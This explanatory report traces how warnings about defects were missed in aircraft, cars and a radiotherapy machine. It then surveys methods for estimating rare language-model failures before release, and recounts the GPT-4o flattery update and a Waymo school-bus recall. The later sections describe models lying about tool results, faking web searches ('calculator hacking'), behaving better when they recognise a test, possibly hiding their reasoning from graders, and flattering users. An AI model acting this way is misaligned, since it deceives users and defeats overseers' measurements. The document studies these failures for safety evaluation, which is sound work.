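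On 12 June 1972, a door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the pilots steered by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in its *Aircraft Accident Report* that the door could appear closed when its latches were not fully engaged. It recommended a lock that could not be closed unless the latches were fully engaged, and a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure.

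The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have legally required airlines to make repairs, but never issued it. According to an FAA account of the accidents, McDonnell Douglas persuaded the agency to let it send out service bulletins instead. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* calls this a "gentleman's agreement". Many airlines made the changes voluntarily.

Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, Convair's head of project engineering, warned his managers that the proposed repairs were inadequate. He expected doors to open and aeroplanes to be lost during the aircraft's 20 or more years of service. Convair did not pass on the warning. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that senior managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problem. They also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because the contract required Convair to object during the design stage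 or pay for later changes, and DC-10s were already coming off the production line.

McDonnell Douglas finished building one of these aircraft for Turkish Airlines three months after issuing the bulletins. Its records showed that workers had made all three modifications, but they had not fitted a plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. Somebody had also adjusted the lock pins and the warning switch incorrectly. On 3 March 1974 a baggage handler in Paris closed the door without unusual effort, and the cockpit warning light went out. Nobody looked through the small window for checking the pins. The door came off at about 11,000 feet, and all 346 people on board died.

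In the earlier accident over Windsor, the door's bolts had failed in the same way and at nearly the same altitude. The FAA explains that the floor suffered less damage over Windsor because it happened to be carrying a lighter load.

Within three days of the Paris crash, the FAA issued a directive. A later version, FAA's *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975), requires airlines to install inspection ports before further flight, according to instructions in a McDonnell Douglas bulletin dated 19 June 1972, a week after Windsor. The floor problem took longer to resolve. The NTSB (1974) urged the FAA to consider partial vents if full ones were impossible, since partial vents could still prevent the floor from collapsing completely.

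In 1989 a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and nine passengers died. FAA's *Boeing 747-122* attributes the opening to a probable latent switch failure combined with a short circuit. The NTSB also blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after an earlier incident with the same kind of door.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars, a bump or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped and the driver lost power assistance for steering and braking, which could cause a crash in which the airbags would not inflate.

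GM knew before the cars went on sale that the switch was too easy to turn. Its engineer Ray DeGiorgio had struggled with other problems in what he called the ["switch from hell"], and in 2002 he approved it even though it did not meet the company's specification. GM's engineers thought of a stalled engine as an inconvenience, because the driver could still steer with some effort. They did not realize that the airbags would not deploy if the switch slipped out of the run position.

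Customers started complaining about stalling when the Cobalt came out in 2004. Members of a safety team tried to reproduce the problem by driving around a company car park (Insurance Journal, 2014), a poor substitute for years of driving on rough roads. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, later investigated for GM. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes a committee that included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would notice when a fault in one part affected another. GM considered several repairs but settled for advising dealers to tell complaining customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

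In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which misled investigators of the older cars. Engineers studying airbag failures noticed that the failures stopped after the 2007 models. A changed switch would have explained the pattern, but the records showed the same part number for both groups of cars, so the engineers looked for other causes.

Outsiders linked the switch to the airbag failures before GM did. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a fatal Cobalt crash suggested in his report that the key's position had kept the airbags from inflating. GM had a copy in its files that year, but the engineers investigating the airbags did not use it. By 2011 the company's outside lawyers were warning of costly verdicts. The engineer assigned to a new investigation discounted the switch as a cause, and the investigation went two years without a result.

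MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that an expert working for a law firm suing GM X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they were different. Even then, nobody immediately told GM's recall committee about the deaths, and the committee waited several more months before starting the recall in February 2014.

The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars. GM counted at least 13 deaths, but its compensation fund, which used broader criteria, eventually accepted 124 death claims. The company dismissed 15 employees. Valukas's team had interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Valukas blamed "group after group and committee after committee" for failing to act or acting too slowly, and found no deliberate cover-up.

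Valukas was also chairman of a law firm that worked for GM, and critics did not accept his account. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a defence against criminal charges. It said that Valukas had ignored the death and injury claims that GM sent to the government under the early-warning rules, and that these claims had revealed the problem as early as 2004. If so, the regulator also had some of the evidence and failed to recognise it.

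### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, engineers added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a sensor stuck at a false reading could make the program push the nose down again each time the pilots raised it.

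Boeing's analysts classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", and the FAA allows major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also didn't apply, so relying on one sensor seemed acceptable.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds, even though the company had left MCAS out of their manuals. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had made the nose drop without simulating the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the several other alarms that a false reading would set off. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification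 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, lists assumptions about pilots' response times among the causes of the crashes.

The first clear warning came on 28 October 2018. Mechanics had fitted a wrongly calibrated sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and on the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The captain reported some faulty instrument readings but did not mention that the crew had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had continued through most of the flight. Mechanics therefore worked on the wrong fault. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

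On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals as an interim measure while Boeing worked on new software. The order did not name MCAS. Like the original analysis, it relied on crews quickly identifying the problem and taking the right steps while many alarms were going off.

In December FAA staff estimated that without a permanent repair the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing finished the software.

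The estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 to 45 years, so at full size the fleet would have had a crash every two or three years. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time. At the same rate per aircraft, they would have had a crash about every 24 to 36 years. A repair that took a few months might therefore have seemed quick enough. But the second crash came only 132 days after the first. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash that soon was at most about 1.5%. It may have been bad luck, but more likely the estimate was too low.

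On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had switched off the tail's motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail with the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes together killed 346 people.

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and did not lift the order for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once per event. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations, which the House committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

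### How the warnings were lost

| Defect | What the analysis missed or left out | From first clear warning to decisive action | Why it took so long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software errors | June 1985 to February 1987 | AECL ruled out overdoses and told hospitals there were no others |
| DC-10 door | A door that only seemed locked | June 1972 to March 1974 | The FAA left the repair to voluntary bulletins |
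| GM switch | The effect on the airbags | 2004 to February 2014 | Nobody combined the complaints, crash reports and design changes |
| 737 MAX | Pilots' slower response amid many alarms | October 2018 to March 2019 | The FAA allowed months for a repair |

Better reporting would have helped in only some of these cases. The Yakima staff might have suspected the Therac-25 if they had known about the Hamilton accident, and a GM engineer with the trooper's report might have looked at the switch years earlier. But McDonnell Douglas, Convair and the FAA all knew about the DC-10's door. They lacked a compulsory repair and someone to check that the plate had been installed. With the 737 MAX, the FAA had an order, an official investigation and a numerical forecast, but still misjudged how long the aircraft could safely fly.

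All four defects also weakened the protection against the danger they created. The Therac-25's beam overwhelmed the detectors, so the operator saw a low dose and gave another. When the DC-10's door came off, the pilots lost controls they needed to land. GM's switch could stop the engine and disable the airbags. The 737 MAX's faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off alarms that distracted the pilots. In each case, an analyst who treated the hazard and the safeguard as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk. Convair's FMEA did better because its analysts traced the effects of an open door as far as the tail.

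### A defect repaired in time

We can't estimate from four famous failures how often the process of reporting and repairing defects fails. If engineers repair a defect after one harmless incident, there is no crash or public inquiry, and usually nobody writes a book about it. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Other engineers have probably written memos as pessimistic as Applegate's about parts that never failed, but nobody has collected them for comparison.

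One well-documented defect that engineers repaired in time was in a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. On 1 August 2005, the aircraft was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when it suddenly pitched up and lost so much speed that its stall warning went off. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

Australian investigators traced the problem to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion. One of its accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the unit was designed to ignore it and use the others. When a second accelerometer failed four years later, a latent software error let the unit use the false readings from the first. By the end of August, the FAA had ordered airlines to go back to an earlier version of the software.

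The Therac-20 had near misses, but they did not lead to a repair until after the accidents with its successor, the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses on the Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and staff had put up with this since the machine arrived. After the Tyler overdoses, the physicist Frank Borger experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription and found the same software error as in the Therac-25. Nobody had been injured because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on. Borger told the FDA, which warned other users. If somebody had investigated the blown fuses earlier, AECL might have learned of the error before it reached a machine without those circuits.

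## Estimating a language model's rare failures before release

The blown fuses on the Therac-20 were a common, harmless symptom of a fault that could kill patients. Researchers look for similar symptoms in language models because a developer can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the queries it will receive. Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day.

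Even if a test of that size finds no failures, the model could still fail many times a day in use. To forecast these failures, researchers have to learn more from each query than whether one answer was acceptable.

### Elicitation probabilities

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% and another with one in a million will probably both look safe to a tester who tries each once. After a thousand tries of each, the first will have produced the behaviour about ten times and the second probably never.

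In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss failures that appear across many answers. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

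Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among a given number of queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. The chance of at least one failure can be high even when the highest elicitation probability is low. For example, if 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

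### Extrapolating to a million queries

The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, much as the worst flood in a century is usually higher than the worst in a decade. To forecast the rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score increases with p. Statisticians have shown that the upper tail of most distributions takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

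Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest score marks the top 1%, so it estimates the worst score to expect among 100 queries. The highest score does the same for 1,000. If these two scores are −1.5 and −1.2, each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.3 to the worst score expected.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
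| 1,000 (measured) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.9 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.6 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.3 | 26% |

None of the developer's 1,000 test queries works even 4% of the time, but the developer should expect the worst of a million queries to work about a quarter of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the few scores behind it. It would drop to 13% if the worst of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 2.5% instead of 3.6%, and rise to 40% if that probability were 5%.

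Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

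The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In most of these cases, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, because the average difference between them was always less than two percentage points.

To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well without an adversary. When they gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking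 power, the average error in the worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many answers to the same query, about 100,000 to see a 1-in-10,000 behaviour ten times. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They generate answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

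To make the copy, the researchers record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference between the two, and add it to the model's activity as it writes. Each answer's weight is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer divided by the probability that the copy would. The researchers can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers divided by the total number of answers.

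Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 times, and the copy does so once in ten, with every harmful answer a thousand times as likely as in the original. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate of the original model's rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If the tester had taken 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

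Angell and colleagues report estimates of about this size from 500 samples. In their tests, importance sampling matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The method can go wrong if the copy makes only some of the failures more common. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each once in 20,000 answers. The copy fails in the first way once in five answers but in the second only once in 100,000. In 500 answers, a tester will almost always see only the first kind and will estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In about one in 200 tests of this size, the second kind will appear with a weight of 5, and the estimate will jump to about 1 in 100. Nearly every estimate is therefore too low, even though the average over many tests is correct.

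Even an accurate estimate may apply only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings were not designed to trick the models. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A developer therefore needs estimates for many queries, and can use them in an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

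Angell and colleagues tried this by using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the response to a new kind of request would be harder. Their method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, and they tested it only on small models that answered single messages without reasoning first.

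### Estimates down to one in a billion

In September 2026 two groups published methods that overcome some of these limits. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the copy instead of adjusting its internal activity. They train it towards something related to the failure that they can measure in every answer. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, they might train the copy to make the delete command more likely. This means they don't need examples of the failure itself, which would be hard to collect if it happens once in a billion times. They also penalise the copy for differing too much from the original, so that it doesn't concentrate on one way of failing.

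The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models. They chose mostly harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's word-by-word probabilities. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would have taken around 100 billion runs. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the new method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the copy.

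These results may not carry over to failures such as deception, where a related training signal is hard to find. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that stable weights among the answers they have seen can't prove they have found every important way of failing.

Outsiders who can't inspect a model need a different approach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The researchers tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by estimating the chance that a random prompt would make the model write 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would waste computing power.

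They began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000. The longest tenth of the new responses exceeded 1,719 tokens. Repeating the process from those prompts gave a set whose longest tenth exceeded 8,118 tokens, and repeating it once more gave a final set in which about a third reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The process took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have produced only one or two such responses.

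The result depends heavily on what counts as a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues build theirs from word fragments using a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates a hundredfold. They warn that their figures are not failure rates in real use. The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same set of strange prompts.

### Choosing how to penalise errors

Researchers also disagree about how to judge an estimate of a very small probability. Squared error, the usual measure, works badly. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate ten times too high gets 100 times the penalty of one ten times too low, although the low estimate is more dangerous. Other measures, based on logarithms or ratios, break down when the estimate is zero, as it often is when a search finds no failures. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates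 to fit the true values, which a developer would not know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published an alternative in July. If q is the true probability and x the estimate, the penalty is:

∫ from q to x of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Ignoring ε, an α of 0 gives squared error (apart from a constant factor), and an α of 1.5 gives equal penalties to estimates ten times too high and ten times too low. With an α of 2, the penalty for the low estimate is about five times that for the high one.

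In the paper's experiments on very small models, the best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates were roughly equal, the paper's own method, which also splits a rare event into stages, beat its strongest rival on two of three models and almost tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while someone deciding which of a hundred possible failures to investigate first may prefer the less biased one.

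### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods start with a behaviour that somebody has already chosen. A developer also wants to know what will go wrong in ordinary use, including failures nobody has thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations for this purpose.

Researchers take conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model grades the replies, and the share it grades as bad is the forecast failure rate. The researchers also search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

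The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, producing disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results.

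Their main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4. They registered a first version before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered a second in April. By then the model was already in use, but they had not looked at the results. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

For nine categories, the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Three changes of model gave 27 cases in which the failure rate could rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts did so seven times (54%).

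This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 cases the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the difficult prompts 16. In three of the 13 cases, the difficult prompts gave no prediction because neither model had failed on any of them, and the researchers counted these ties as errors. The simulation's advantage is still real, because a test that never produces a failure is of little use for forecasting.

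The simulation was worse at predicting the actual rates. Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple guess that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where they were fairly stable. The table shows four categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

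| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold increase in lying about tools, which a developer relying on the old rates would have missed. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method at present.

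Calculator hacking is also the researchers' best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal new failures. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated search found it when they later simulated that model's release. Calculator hacking was a single, fairly common behaviour, so the result gives little idea of how many rarer ones the search would miss.

### Sources of error and the smallest detectable rate

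A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations had not changed, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changed conversations, they then compared this replay with one that differed only in using GPT-5.2's conversations.

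The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

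Rates also vary while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's use than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changes the instructions it gives its models. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that estimates from simulated deployment are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model gives 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

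An unknown behaviour must be more common than a known one to be detected, because somebody has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues checked 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new behaviours. They assumed that their search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, and if there were at most ten new kinds of behaviour, they could be 95% confident of finding every one more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

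One suggestion for finding rarer failures is to replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance. This is importance sampling applied to the queries instead of the answers. It would not help with failures that depend on a new feature, since no old conversation includes that feature.

### Changing users and fallible graders

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release will be of the same kind as the test queries, and deployment simulation relies on much the same assumption. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 old conversations. After release, 1% of its conversations involve a new feature, and it fails in one of every 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate doubles, and none of the additional failures would have appeared in a replay of the old conversations. People who want to misuse a model also change their queries when the old ones stop working.

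Williams and colleagues measured the effect of using older data by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The increase is modest for conversations at least a year old, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private data. But WildChat consists of ordinary chat, and the result may not apply to models that use tools or carry out long tasks.

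The estimates also depend on the grader. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, and the grader recognises every case but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. About ten of every 11 flagged replies will be harmless, and the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate. A grader that misses most failures can make the measured rate too low. Because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, a forecast can match the later measurement even though both miss the same failures. Detecting those failures requires independent evidence, such as users' complaints or people reading a sample of the unflagged replies.

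To identify deception and similar behaviour, the graders also read the model's written reasoning. One category is stating something as true when the reasoning indicates that it is false. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write down less of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception could then fall while the true rate stayed the same.

### Models that recognise tests

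Any of these estimates can be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test conversations, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because the weights correct for the changes to the copy, and the result is still an estimate of how the original model behaves on queries that look like tests.

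Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. In the example above, a model that suspected a test in only about 5% of simulated conversations would misbehave in them at almost its full rate.

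This experiment shows only that the model can tell the difference when asked. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning for signs that it did so unprompted. In two groups of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, it mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the simulation, the rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

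A low average rate of test recognition could still hide a problem if the model suspects a test mainly when it has an opportunity to do something harmful. A reader of a forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked whether the situations that raise suspicion overlap with those that allow harm. The reply was that one trigger for suspicion, in both real and simulated use, is a tool returning an error or a file changing unexpectedly. Models also often misbehave in those situations, according to Williams and colleagues, so researchers should measure test recognition separately for them.

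### Simulated tools and longer tasks

Tools are difficult to simulate because their results depend on the outside world. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading and changing files. If OpenAI let an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems, the model might leak data or damage something. Williams and colleagues instead have another language model simulate the result of each tool call.

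They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. Without these extra resources, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

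The rates of misbehaviour in simulated sessions with GPT-5.4 also came close to those in real ones. This was easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions and was likely to make similar tool calls again. The original session is less helpful when a new model makes different calls, and a new kind of failure may well begin with unfamiliar ones. A more capable model might also notice flaws in the simulation that GPT-5.4 missed. If 1% of the invented tool results contain a noticeable mistake, about 63% of sessions with 100 tool calls will have at least one.

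For ordinary chat, the researchers simulate only the next reply. In early experiments, continuing the conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But some harms, such as encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the model, develop over many messages. The forecast for that category was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1. The forecast may have been too low because the earlier replies in each replayed conversation came from GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.4 had no chance to build the relationship itself.

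## What incidents in use have revealed about AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users. According to VentureBeat (2025), it praised almost any idea a user proposed and even supported delusions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and the defect was so common that a single conversation could reveal it, so a shortage of test queries doesn't explain why OpenAI missed it.

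### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. It used standard sets of questions to measure the model's maths, coding and chat. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, and bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

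The new model did well on the question sets, and the users seemed to like it. Some OpenAI staff thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of them explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the good results and a few people's unease, and it released the model.

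OpenAI's early explanation for the flattery is that several changes in the update interacted. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on a mixture of signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and its data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

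The A/B test probably had the same weakness as the training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI used their ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, so testing it on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the flattering version in less than a week.

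OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. These trials will help with this kind of defect only if OpenAI asks the volunteers about more than whether they like the model.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Two reasonable features combined to cause a defect in Waymo's cars. The cars already tried not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, past the flashing red lights and the extended stop arm. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

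Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, learned of the problem from the press. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around the front of a bus while children were getting off. The agency had no public complaints or early-warning data on the problem. Those channels work best when private owners complain and dealers make repairs, but Waymo owns all of its cars. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that the same thing had likely happened before.

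The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents involving Waymo's cars, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo about them on NHTSA's behalf. The district wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its latest software was safe enough.

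Waymo's engineers noticed the rising number of incidents in October and found the cause. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the company made the recall official in December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

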